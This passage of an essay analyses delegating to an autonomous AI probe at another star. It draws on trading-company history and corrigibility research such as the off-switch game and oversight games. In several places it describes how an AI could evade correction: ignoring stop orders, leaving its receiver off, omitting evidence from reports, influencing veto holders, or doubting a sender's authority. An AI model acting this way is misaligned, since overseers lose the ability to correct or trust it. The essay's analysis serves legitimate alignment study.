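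At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer scores 0.4. At worst, a hostile AI claims that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. These figures match the known total of 40%, so checking the total doesn't reveal the lie. The designer then treats the larger group, 60% of all patients, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

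Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the AI can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI gets only a fact that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. The limit also reduces the possible benefit, so a designer who is confident in the AI should allow it more influence and a pessimistic one should allow none.

A principal could do the same with a probe by letting the agent spend 1% of the fuel as it likes. The comparison is imperfect because the AI in their model only advises and someone else acts. Limiting the agent to a small share of the fuel also offers little protection if that share is enough to crash the probe into a planet.

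### Writing the mandate

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes tasks by features such as how easy the result is to check and how far the effects can be undone. Work that is hard to check needs a more trustworthy agent or expensive supervision. Irreversible acts, such as making a financial trade, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

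A delay of years makes more acts irreversible. If an act's damage becomes permanent after five years, a supervisor on the spot has plenty of time to undo it, but a principal on Earth would need at least 8.6 years. The principal therefore has to treat the act as irreversible when writing the agent's mandate, unless the agent itself can be relied on to notice and repair the damage.

A mandate for a probe at Alpha Centauri might contain the following clauses.

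| Type of clause | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Where to point the cameras | Conditions change quickly and mistakes cost little |
| Resource cap | At most 5% of the fuel on unplanned visits in any 8.6 years | Limits the loss before Earth can intervene |
| Reserved decision | Whether to leave the first planet for another; stay until an answer comes | The decision can wait |
| Forbidden act | Landing on a world that may have life, or risking a crash there | The harm could be permanent |
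| Expiry date | Permission for unplanned visits ends after 20 years unless renewed | Lets the principal reconsider |

The resource cap covers a period as well as a total because an order to stop can't arrive until at least 8.6 years after the first misuse. Under this clause, a badly biased agent could waste no more than 5% of the fuel on unplanned visits before the order arrived. The cap has to apply to all such visits together, because an agent could stay within a per-visit limit and still use up the fuel.

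Each reserved decision needs a default that the probe can safely follow while it waits. The mandate should also say what the agent may do if the orbit turns out to be unstable or power is running out.

The principal has to decide whether to renew a permission well before it expires. Signals take 4.3 years each way, so to renew a permission that ends 20 years after arrival, Earth has to send the renewal by year 15.7. The latest report it could use would have left the probe in year 11.4, so the principal would be judging 20 years of conduct on little more than the first half. A permission that expired within 8.6 years of arrival could not be renewed in time based on anything the probe had done there.

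A broken antenna could also keep a renewal from arriving, and if the whole mandate then lapsed at once, an otherwise healthy mission could end. It would be safer for the agent to fall back to a narrower mandate, under which it would finish the main survey and maintain itself but make no more unplanned visits.

A mandate that works well for its author can also be bad for everyone else. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues the goals of its operator, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. A space agency might accept some risk of revealing Earth's position to another civilisation to make a discovery, but the rest of humanity would share that risk. The operator should not decide alone whether a mandate allows such risks.

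### Precise rules and general principles

A principal can write limits as precise rules, such as "do not land", or as general principles, such as "do not endanger living things". Trading companies whose staff worked months away from head office had to make the same choice.

The strongest reason to use principles is that nobody can list every situation in advance. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein formalize this point in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*. In many standard models, a contract can cover every contingency, and delegation does no better than central control. Their paper examines contracts that can cover only a limited number of contingencies, in which case the flexibility of delegation can give it an advantage. A mandate for an AI system sent to another star would certainly be incomplete in this way.

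A probe told "Do not land" could obey perfectly and still run out of fuel in a low orbit and eventually fall into the atmosphere. A capable agent that followed the principle of protecting living things would see the danger and move to a higher orbit in time. But it might also decide that the principle required it to deflect an asteroid from the planet, an intervention nobody on Earth had considered.

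Principles leave more to the agent's interpretation than instructions do, so its bias can affect the result more. They are also harder to enforce after the fact. People on Earth could find out from a few bytes whether a probe had landed. To judge whether it had endangered living things, they would need to know what it had measured, what it had concluded and what else it could have done. The link might be too slow to carry all that.

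Rules have a related weakness if the agent follows them without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues warn about the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an agent carries out without question. They want AI agents to notice when a request is technically allowed but doubtful in context, and then to challenge it or ask a person to check. An agent at Alpha Centauri could still notice such a request, but it would wait 8.6 years for a person's reply. The mandate would have to specify which reading of the request to follow in the meantime. For an irreversible act, that should normally be the more cautious one.

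Precise prohibitions suit the few acts that could do permanent harm, because being too strict usually means only a lost opportunity. Principles suit the many minor, reversible choices, where a rule would often be wrong and a mistake would matter little. An agent could also use principles to find gaps in the prohibitions, such as the decaying orbit, but the principal should let it use them only to add restrictions. If a principle could also lift a prohibition, a persuasive enough argument could lead the probe to land.

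### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some people would object to sending such an agent at all. Tomašev and colleagues use "fully autonomous" for an agent that can pursue any number of sub-goals without explicit checks or permissions. They note that people would have to trust it with moral decisions and may never choose to do so, because present-day agents are very poor at making them. The objection is even stronger at another star, where nobody could correct a moral error for 8.6 years. By then, the people who had approved the agent might be dead or out of office.

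Delegation theory gives the objection some support. Alonso and Matouschek's result on unlimited delegation and the total trust condition both count against giving an agent full discretion, and neither depends on how capable current AI systems are. A more capable agent would make fewer errors but could still be biased.

The usual reply is that an agent without discretion is of little use. Korinek and Balwit point out that a principal gains from an agent's knowledge and skill only by leaving the agent enough freedom to use them. Refusing all autonomy would mean relying on fixed programs for urgent decisions at Alpha Centauri, or not going. Tomašev and colleagues don't rule out more open-ended autonomy, provided there are mechanisms to make it safe.

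The reply is a convincing defence of discretion, but it doesn't justify an unlimited mandate. A probe can be unreachable for years and still be allowed to choose only its observations and repairs.

Nobody nearby can enforce the limits on a distant agent, so they depend on the agent's willingness to respect them. An agent with a modest bias might still keep to its mandate, as the one in the fuel example does. An agent with no regard for the mandate would ignore the cap, however well it was drafted. The principal can guard against such an agent only through what it builds into the machine or leaves out. A probe with no lander cannot make a soft landing, and one with little spare fuel cannot travel far from its first planet. Either could still crash, so the principal must trust the agent to some extent even with these physical limits.

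## Human agents who worked months away from their employers

Long before spacecraft, trading companies relied on agents whom nobody nearby could overrule. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an article in The Space Review, cites these companies as precedents for governing across light-speed delays, but doesn't examine how well they controlled their staff. Researchers have used the companies' ship logs, letters and accounts to test this.

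The English East India Company sent its first fleet to Asia in 1601. Its employees there often worked six to eight months from London (Erikson and Bearman, 2006, *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*), so a question and its answer took at least 12 to 16 months. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670 to buy furs in what is now northern Canada, sent written instructions by annual ship (Walsh, 1985, *By Packtrain and Steam*). Its London committee wrote to Humphrey Marten, who ran the Albany post, on 8 May 1770, and he wrote back on 2 September. He had to wait for the 1771 ship to get an answer to any question in his letter.

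A wait of 12 to 16 months is between a ninth and a sixth of the 8.6-year round-trip delay to Alpha Centauri. No spacecraft has had a communication delay nearly as close to that length.

### What London could find out

East India Company captains chose their routes once they were in Asia, and resident merchants, called factors, bought goods through local brokers. The directors learned about prices and performance mainly from these same employees, who had reasons to distort their reports.

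Signed evidence did not always settle a dispute. In 1617 the factors at Surat in India sent the preacher William Lesk home with signed eyewitness statements accusing him of drunkenness and attempted murder. Lesk denied everything in person, and many of the company's leaders doubted the written account.

*Masters and Servants* (Stephen, 2006) describes a similar problem at Hudson Bay. In 1736 the London committee complained that staff were smuggling brandy, which they could trade privately for furs. William Bevan, who ran the Moose post, replied that such smuggling was unknown there and "almost impossible". Two years later his successor reported that hundreds of gallons of brandy had come ashore in one year. A bundle of fox skins that bore Bevan's name and was not listed on the invoice also turned up in a cask. The committee could catch this kind of fraud because the furs came home, whereas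 a probe at Alpha Centauri would send back only data.

### Captains who disobeyed

Erikson and Bearman reconstructed 4,572 East India Company voyages between 1601 and 1833. By 1680 the company had given up trading between Asian ports and wanted its ships to load and come home. But it allowed officers cargo space for their own goods on trips between those ports, which gave captains a reason to stay and trade for themselves. The company leased its ships, and the fees it paid when they were late probably cost it up to 36% of the profits in a sailing season.

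Captains didn't record their unauthorised trade, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than that season's average and returned to a port it had already visited, other than by simply shuttling between two ports. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 met both conditions.

Captains' experience provides a check on this measure, since private traders needed to know the local markets. Among captains who had already visited one of the regions on their route, 18% of voyages counted as private trade, compared with 66% among those who had visited four or more. But 26% also counted among captains who had visited none, and these captains often missed the sailing season, so the measure probably includes some honest delays.

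Deleting the private voyages from a map of links between ports split the networks of 1712, 1720 and 1728 into two unconnected parts each. In every period, this damaged the network more than deleting an equal number of other voyages to the same destinations. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to discover ports that later joined the network.

Erikson and Bearman conclude that captains' disobedience linked Asian markets in ways the directors had never planned, and gave the company steadier supplies and better price information. However, they measured connections, not profits. Part of the result also follows from how they defined private trade, because long, looping voyages tend to connect more ports whatever the captain's motive.

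The autonomy that helped the company could also lead to terrible harm to other people. In 1753 Captain Henry Kent, who was supposed to be sailing to Bengal, spent months in Madagascar. He took 74 enslaved people on board, put down a revolt, and collected another 71 from a second company ship. The company was not officially in the slave trade at the time.

The study supports letting an agent explore, but not tolerating disobedience. The captains made their discoveries by visiting places that the company in London hadn't thought of, and a mandate can permit such visits within a cap on fuel. The company could also recover from a bad voyage, and it regained control of its captains later in the eighteenth century, whereas a principal could not reverse the contamination of a living planet.

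The Dutch East India Company tried to supervise its agents more closely by running its Asian trade from a headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta. Erikson and Bearman, drawing on work by the sociologist Julia Adams, report that officials there protected existing income and failed to pursue direct trade with China. The headquarters shortened the delay for the agents below it, but its officials were themselves distant agents with their own interests.

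### Bonds, pay and dismissal

The East India Company made its staff swear oaths and put up bonds, money they would lose if they broke the rules. Erikson and Bearman report that these failed to secure obedience. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, also finds that bonds and salaries did little, and credits private trade combined with the threat of dismissal. Employees used company resources to trade for themselves, which made a job worth far more than its salary, and they would lose that income if they were dismissed.

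The privilege of private trade gave employees a reason to keep their jobs, but it also tempted captains to delay their ships, which may explain the company's complaints. Its effects also varied between organisations. Ruef analysed records of more than half a million seafarers employed by the Dutch company over nearly a century. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command. When the company put private trade first, social bonds were more effective at preventing desertion.

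The Hudson's Bay Company relied more on prohibition. In 1680 its committee ordered that private letters to the bay be read before they were sent, and it later sent customs officers to meet a returning ship. Under a 1739 rule, anyone who traded privately could lose their wages and any company shares, and have to pay three times the value of the goods.

The company also used rewards. Broyles (1998), in *The Master's Measure*, studied the pay of its three captains between 1726 and 1736. Each earned £72 a year in wages and usually a £60 bonus. After William Coats lost a ship, he received no bonus until the company cleared him of blame, when it gave him £20. All three captains made ten voyages, so the pay may have helped to keep them. It did not stop Coats from trading illicitly, and the company dismissed him for it in 1751. In 1744 a passenger saw a lively trade with Inuit from George Spurrell's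 ship, but Spurrell seems never to have been suspected and later joined the company's governing committee.

From 1700 the company also let staff trap animals and keep half the proceeds. The head of Albany earned about £76 this way in 1725, on top of a £100 salary, but the practice gave anyone trading privately an excuse for having furs. In 1770 the committee ended the payments to officers, raised their salaries and gave them a commission on the company's own furs. Marten welcomed the change, admitted that he had been setting aside 250 to 300 marten skins a year, and sent that year's skins home for the company.

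Economists have used this company to argue that control was possible despite long delays. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), Carlos and Nicholas argue that its contracts, checks and social structure limited self-serving behaviour. In *Managing the Manager* (1993), they fitted a principal-agent model to its records and concluded that the company had its managers under control. That conclusion depends on how well the model captures behaviour that people were trying to hide. Marten's admission shows that a senior manager could break the rules for years.

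Geography probably helped too. Staff at Hudson Bay had almost no way to get furs to Europe except on the company's own ships. The Royal African Company, which traded in gold and enslaved people, also banned private trade and raised pay in 1680, increasing its top agent's salary from £400 to £1,100. But rival traders worked all along the African coast, so a dishonest agent could easily find buyers or another job. Stephen reports that the company had effectively stopped trading by the 1720s, though it had also lost its monopoly in 1698. Similar pay reforms could therefore have very different results, depending on agents' other options.

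### Reputation among merchants

Merchants without a large company behind them could rely on reputation. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and hired one another as agents abroad. He argues from their surviving letters that they shared news of cheating, and that an agent who stole from one merchant would lose future work from all of them.

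Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's account in 2012, arguing that the letters contain little evidence of collective punishment and that the traders also used courts. If Greif is right, collective punishment can work despite slow communication, because it still matters to the agent when it comes a year or two later. But it works only if the agent wants more work and other employers hear what happened. The East India Company's directors thought that family ties and merchant coalitions would be hard to adapt to an operation of their size.

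### The Battle of New Orleans

British and American negotiators in Ghent signed a treaty to end the War of 1812 on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, British troops attacked New Orleans and suffered about 2,000 casualties. The treaty reached Washington on 14 February.

The war was still going on when the battle took place, although people often describe it as already over. Under the treaty, fighting would stop only when both governments had ratified it, and the United States did not do so until mid-February. Faster news might still have led the commanders to agree to a truce.

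The negotiators allowed for slow news by setting dates by which captains in each region should have heard of the peace. Each side had to return ships captured after those dates, which ranged from 12 days after ratification off most of the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant seas. On 30 June 1815, about six weeks after the date for those waters, the American warship *Peacock* still attacked an East India Company vessel near Java. The vessel's commander had said that the war was over, but the American captain suspected a trick. He released the ship once he had seen proof. An agent at Alpha Centauri would likewise need its own way to check that an unexpected order is genuine.

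### What the telegraph changed

In *Under the Wire* (2003), the historian David Paull Nickles compares diplomatic crises before and after the arrival of the telegraph. He argues that the telegraph moved control towards foreign ministries but left envoys with some independence. This suggests that delay was not the only reason agents acted alone.

A fast link was not enough to make agents follow instructions. India had been connected to London by telegraph for years when Lord Lytton, the British viceroy, sent a mission towards Afghanistan in September 1878, although the government in London had told him to wait. The Afghans turned the mission back, and war followed in November. In southern Africa, which the telegraph cable from Britain had not yet reached, Sir Henry Bartle Frere also acted against the government's wishes when he started a war with the Zulu kingdom in January 1879.

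Lytton and Frere both went ahead, though Lytton could have had an answer quickly and Frere could not. Two cases can't show how often governors disobeyed, and Nickles's histories don't measure how far their discretion shrank on average. But the two cases show that delay isn't the only cause of disobedience, since an agent with different aims may ignore an order that arrives in time.

### Crews with delayed contact

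Experiments on space crews can separate the effects of delay from those of discretion. In 2009 six men spent 105 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. During the last five weeks they had more control over their work, and their messages to mission control were delayed. Nick Kanas and colleagues, who also studied crews in other simulations, reported in 2010 that crews liked having more autonomy and still met their goals. In the Moscow experiment, mission control staff reported some anxiety and confusion about their role. The crew's mood improved, but this may also have been because the experiment was nearly over.

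In a later NASA-funded study of communication delay on the International Space Station, Natalie Kintz and colleagues (2016) had three astronauts and 18 support staff carry out tasks with and without a one-way delay of 50 seconds. With the delay, the astronauts' well-being and the quality of communication fell, and stress and frustration rose. In interviews, the astronauts said the delay caused the most trouble in tasks that required a lot of communication, especially when they had little freedom to proceed alone.

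The results of both studies support giving a crew discretion over routine work that would otherwise need frequent messages. However, the groups were small, and the studies relied heavily on self-reports. Every crew member also shared the mission's basic aims and expected to go home soon, so the results are weak evidence about an agent with different aims, or one that nobody could reach for years.

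### Which controls would work on an AI system

Human agents usually hoped to return home, owned property, feared disgrace and shared much of their employers' culture. Many of the companies' controls depended on these facts.

| Control | How companies used it | Equivalent for an AI system at Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Interviews and references | Yes, and engineers can test the same system many times |
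| Bonds and fines | The agent lost money | None, unless the system values something the principal can take away |
| Share of the gains | Private trade or commission | Possible, if the system values something the principal can offer |
| Dismissal | A replacement came by ship | Weak, because the system must accept the order |
| Reputation | A cheat lost future work | Weak, because the system may not care about later work |
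| Inspection | Staff checked cargo and accounts | Partial, because only data comes back |
| Supplies | Posts needed goods from home | None, if the probe is self-sufficient |
| Shared culture | Staff knew what employers expected | Uncertain |

The principal of an AI system has the clearest advantage over these employers when selecting an agent. East India Company directors could ask about an applicant's character, but they couldn't test copies of him on a thousand simulated voyages. Even so, a system that behaves well in tests might not behave well at another star.

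Rewards are harder to transfer from human agents to AI systems. A principal could promise a probe time for its own observing projects if it kept to its mandate. This would work only if the probe wanted that time, so its makers might have to build in that desire, which could bias its decisions.

Dismissal would also lose most of its effect. Even if the principal launched a replacement on the day it learned of misconduct, the new probe would arrive more than 44 years after the offence. A spare system already on board could take over sooner, but it might share the flaw that caused the misconduct.

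Shared culture is the most uncertain of these controls. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may understand what its principal would consider disgraceful better than many of the companies' employees did. But understanding what is disgraceful does not guarantee fear of disgrace. Marten set the skins aside even though he knew that his employers forbade private trade.

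An agent's dependence on its principal for supplies may be the control that the principal would miss most. Even a dishonest captain needed the company's ships, warehouses and protection to make money, and a fur post needed new trade goods from London. A probe that could repair itself and make its own fuel would need no supplies from Earth, so its principal could not control it by withholding them.

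## Deferring to people whose answer arrives late

If a probe at Alpha Centauri needs no supplies from Earth, its principal can correct it only if the probe cooperates. Researchers use *corrigibility* to mean an AI system's readiness to let its principals stop or correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) restates four conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible system shuts down when someone presses its off button. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button, to press it itself, or to build machines that don't obey shutdown commands.

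The second condition covers more behavior at another star than in a laboratory. A probe could block a stop order by leaving its receiver off, or make one less likely by omitting a worrying picture from its report.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses uncertainty to explain why a machine with a task to finish would let anyone switch it off. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what *U* is. It can act at once, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

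A rational human who knows *U* will allow the action if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative. Asking is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the values of *U* the robot thinks possible, weighted by their probability. Without asking, the best the robot can expect is the larger of E[*U*] and 0. Asking is worth at least that much, and more whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

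Suppose a probe is deciding whether to drop one of its small landers on a barren moon. It estimates an 80% chance that its principal would value the result at +10, and a 20% chance that the principal had other plans for the lander and would value the result at −20. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the principal would forbid the drop in the bad case.

The argument works only because the human's answer carries information. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that the advantage of asking falls to zero as the robot becomes certain, and that a fully certain robot will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake. Their example of a human who makes mistakes is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch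 within reach.

### Adding years of delay

In the original game, the human answers immediately and asking carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, examines what happens without such assumptions. Another assumption is that the game lasts a single round, so a robot that shuts down gives up no later chances to act or learn. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results also require human feedback to carry no penalty.

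An answer that takes 8.6 years isn't free. The following way of including the delay is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that waiting reduces the value of the action to a fraction δ of what it was. The probe should then ask only if

δ E[max(*U*, 0)] > max(E[*U*], 0).

If the value falls by 10% a year, δ is 0.9 to the power of 8.6, or about 0.40. Asking about the lander is then worth 3.2 and acting is still worth 4, so the probe drops the lander without asking. At this rate, it would ask if the delay were shorter than about 6.6 years.

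Now suppose the lander is the probe's last, and a mistake would mean a loss of 35 instead of 20. Acting is now worth only 1. Asking is still worth 3.2 because the principal would prevent the bad outcome, so the probe waits.

| Loss if the principal objects | Acting now | Asking with no delay | Asking with a delay of 8.6 years | Better choice at Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | Act |
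| 35 | 1 | 8 | 3.2 | Ask |
| 60 | −4 | 8 | 3.2 | Ask |

More generally, if the action gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*, asking is better when

(1 − *p*)*L* > (1 − *δ*)*pG*.

The left side is the expected loss that asking prevents, and the right side is the expected gain lost by waiting. A longer delay increases the right side, and higher stakes increase the left. A delay of years is therefore a good reason to stop asking about small matters, but a probe should still ask about serious ones if it can safely wait.

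The delay also makes overconfidence more dangerous. With no delay, any doubt makes asking worthwhile. At Alpha Centauri, the probe with one lander left would stop asking once it was more than about 85% sure of approval. Suppose it wrongly put the chance of approval at 99%. Near Earth it would still ask, since asking would seem worth 9.9 and acting 9.55. At Alpha Centauri, asking would seem worth only 4.0, so it would act without asking.

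If the decision window is shorter than the delay, δ is zero and asking is worth no more than doing nothing, as with the comet that stays within reach for three years. The probe would then act whenever its own estimate was positive. A principal that doesn't want the probe to take some kinds of action on this basis has to forbid them in the mandate.

### When each side sees part of the situation

The original game assumes that the human knows everything that matters. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption and illustrate the effect with an example in which some files on a computer need to be deleted. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. An AI assistant has obtained code that suits one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which.

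| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always asks, the human does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which scores 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that loses 1 at worst, and asks only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. The best plan has the assistant bypass the human half the time, even though both want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational.

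A probe and its principal would be in a similar position, since the probe would know far more about the moon, and people on Earth would know what they wanted and what science had learned since the launch. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Overconfidence could therefore undermine deference in another way, because a probe that believed it understood its principal completely would see no point in waiting for an answer.

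If an AI or its principal could tell the other everything it had observed, the other could safely make every decision, but a link like Voyager 1's could not carry that much. Garber and colleagues show that a limited exchange of messages never lowers the best achievable result, but can lead the AI to defer less often. A bigger antenna might therefore lead to better decisions and fewer questions, which is good only if the probe and its principal really do have the same aims.

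### When the system has the wrong idea of what people want

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a human's goals while learning what they are. Carey's paper examines a case where the machine may have a programming error. The system can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In one system out of ten, the error has reversed a sign, so the system counts the −50 as +54.

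The faulty system takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. A shutdown order doesn't help, because the system's estimated gain from continuing is at least 2. The disaster happens in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the game can yield in the other cases. Uncertainty about the human's wishes doesn't protect anyone here, because the error is in how the system interprets whatever it learns.

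Carey then makes the system obey shutdown orders automatically, whatever it calculates. The human can average 0.9 by ordering the safe option and shutting down any system that disobeys. But if the system can avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works, the losses return. Carey concludes that people need a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of software being correct, rather than on the system's entire model of human values.

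A probe at Alpha Centauri would not need to evade a shutdown command to complete a harmful act that takes less than 8.6 years, because news of the act and the command sent in response would take that long to travel. An automatic stop would still be useful against slower harms, such as a probe building copies of itself for decades.

### What asking costs, and who gains from a weaker veto

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes a penalty for asking in its model. At each step, an AI agent either acts alone or asks, and a human either trusts the agent or checks. The human can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human checks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent cases where nobody can intervene by force, so the game fits a distant probe better than most models of oversight do.

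Their main theorem is that acting alone can't make the human worse off if it benefits the agent. This requires that the agent and the human have sufficiently linked incentives, and that being asked more often doesn't in itself benefit the human. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same score, with penalties for unsafe acts, for asking and for checking.

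In one test, researchers put lava on an efficient route that an agent had learned across a grid. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and checking. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and picked a safe step at random. After about 2,500 rounds of training, the pair had stopped entering the lava, and each was intervening on about 28% of steps. In a second test, language models played both the agent and the human in 144 tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, so its results are not yet evidence about real supervisors.

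With those values, asking is worthwhile for a single step if the risk of an unsafe step is above 0.4%. If waiting for an answer made the penalty for asking a hundred times as large, the risk would have to exceed 40%. Overman and Bayati also prove that the players can reach a safe arrangement with as little oversight as possible, but only if one exists. A probe must therefore have a safe option whenever no answer can arrive in time. The pair would also have to learn before launch when to ask, since 2,500 exchanges with Alpha Centauri would take more than 21,000 years.

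*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a more pessimistic analysis. Clark considers an agent that regards its goal as settled, meaning that it doesn't expect an override to teach it anything or catch its mistakes. If people have a probability *v* of overriding the agent, and an override would set back its goal by *L* on average, the agent expects to lose *vL* by leaving the veto alone. For instance, a 10% chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 5, so halving that chance is worth 2.5 to the agent.

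Clark argues that this holds even if the goal is benevolent. An agent devoted to human welfare has no reason to get rid of humanity, but it may still have a reason to influence the few people who hold the veto. A probe could do so just by choosing which evidence to send home.

An override that arrives after 8.6 years interrupts less of the agent's work, which weakens the agent's incentive to avoid it but also makes the veto less useful to the principal. Clark describes a strategy called bypass, in which an agent makes its goal independent of anything people control. People who sent a self-sufficient probe to another star would put it close to that position from the day it arrived.

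The incentive can reverse if the agent expects correction to be useful. It can expect this without doubting its goal, as long as it thinks it will make mistakes and people will catch some of them. Clark only conjectures that trained systems tend to regard their goals as settled. The paper cites contrary evidence from a study in which only five of 25 leading models behaved differently when they thought nobody was monitoring them.

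### A stop order based on an old picture

The formal models leave out most of what makes late orders difficult. Suppose a probe on an asteroid reports in year 0 that its drill is overheating. The principal orders it to stop drilling, and the order arrives in year 8.6. But in year 1 the probe discovered that the drill was fine and the thermometer was broken.

The probe wrote the reports, so it knows what its principal had read when the order left Earth. It also knows when its principal will have read the rest. News of the thermometer fault reached Earth in year 5.3, so a cancellation could arrive in year 9.6. The probe would therefore lose about one year of drilling by obeying the outdated order. If year 9.6 passes without a cancellation, the principal may have read the news and still want the drill to stop. If the probe had discovered the fault only in year 8, it would have had to wait until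 year 16.6 for a cancellation, and would have lost much more drilling time by obeying.

A stop order can be worth obeying even if it is often mistaken. The action in the earlier example has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 20. Suppose the principal stops every bad action, but also stops a fraction *f* of the good ones because its information is old. The probe then gains on average by ignoring a stop order only if 8*f* is greater than 4, so the principal would have to stop more than half of all good actions. If the possible loss is 35, the principal would have to stop more than 87.5% of them.

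Another reason to obey a stop order is that the principal may have sent it because they no longer trust the probe's judgement, and newer data from the probe can't settle that doubt. A probe that disobeyed stop orders whenever it believed it knew better would be hardest to stop when its judgement was faulty, which is when people would most need to stop it.

Stopping isn't always safe. If an order to shut down the engine arrives while the probe is braking into orbit, obeying immediately would send it out of the system for good. A stop order should therefore mean "go to the nearest safe state and stay there", and the principal should define the safe states before launch. The probe could then finish braking, but it could not start the next task on the grounds that the order was old.

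### Two orders on their way

Suppose an order to leave for a second planet reaches the probe in year 8.6, when an order to stay is already on its way. The probe can easily follow a rule to obey the latest order it has received, but it may burn the fuel before the second order arrives.

One remedy is for the probe to wait before carrying out an order it couldn't reverse. If it waited a year, it would receive any correction the principal sent within a year of the order. That adds only about 12% to a round trip of 8.6 years. The probe could also use its own records to decide how long to wait. If something important changed in year 3, the news would reach Earth in year 7.3, and a revised order could arrive in year 11.6. Delaying departure until then would make sense if the second planet would still be worth visiting, but not if the route was about to close.

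The rule that the latest message wins fails when the orders come from different people. If two agencies share control and disagree, it favors whichever transmitted last. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has described how a corrigible agent might handle two conflicting principals. The agent first checks that they really disagree, then chooses the instruction with the smaller impact and explains why. That would usually keep the probe where it is. This approach also gives the more cautious agency a veto, so the mandate should state whether the founders intended that.

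### A sender who may not be the principal

During a 40-year voyage, a government could fall, an agency could close, or someone could steal the codes that authenticate its orders. A digital signature shows that the sender had the correct key, but not that they were authorized to use it. News about who is in charge would reach the probe 4.3 years late, so an official dismissed in year 10 could send orders that looked valid until year 14.3.

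The probe should demand more proof for an order that could do more harm. Obeying a doubtful message to pause would lose some time, while acting on doubtful permission to land on a planet that may have life could cause permanent harm. A principal could therefore let any one of several keyholders pause the probe, but require most of them to agree before giving it new powers.

If the probe needs little evidence that a pause order is genuine, someone with a single stolen key could keep it idle for years. Requiring strong evidence is more dangerous, because a probe whose goals favor continuing could almost always find some reason to doubt the sender. The principal should set the tests before launch, so that the probe doesn't decide how much doubt justifies ignoring an order after it has read the order.

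### An order that hasn't come

Suppose the probe asks in year 0 for permission to drop its last lander and has no answer by year 10. The principal may still be deciding, or may have said no in a message that was lost. The agency may no longer exist, or the probe's receiver may be faulty.

Treating silence as permission would be a serious mistake, because every breakdown of the link would count as approval and the probe would have a reason not to repair its antenna. Regular signals from Earth would remove some of the uncertainty. If short monthly messages kept arriving without the answer, the probe could tell that the link worked and that it should keep waiting.

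Acting on a predicted answer before the real one arrives is a more tempting mistake. In year 5, the probe might estimate that Earth has received its request and that its principal is 80% likely to have agreed, then act to avoid waiting another 3.6 years for the message. The 80% comes from the probe's own model of its principal, so this is the same as acting without asking, and is worth less than waiting when a mistake would lose 35. Only the real answer can correct an error in that model. Until it arrives, the probe could still move into position for the drop, provided it used little fuel and could move back.

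### Obeying the words or anticipating the wishes

All these cases raise the same disagreement about whether a distant system should do what its orders say or what its principals would want if they had its information.

The best argument for anticipating wishes is that people give orders for a purpose, and old orders often stop serving it. Suppose the principal has told the probe to photograph a moon every day until further notice. The motor that turns the camera begins to fail, and each movement may be its last. In three months the probe will pass a much more interesting moon. People on Earth would want the probe to save the motor for that moon, and would be dismayed to learn 4.3 years later that it had worn the motor out by following the old order. Clark cites formal work by Milli and colleagues that supports this view. When people don't always choose what serves their own aims, a machine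 that infers those aims and acts on them can do better for them than one that follows their instructions.

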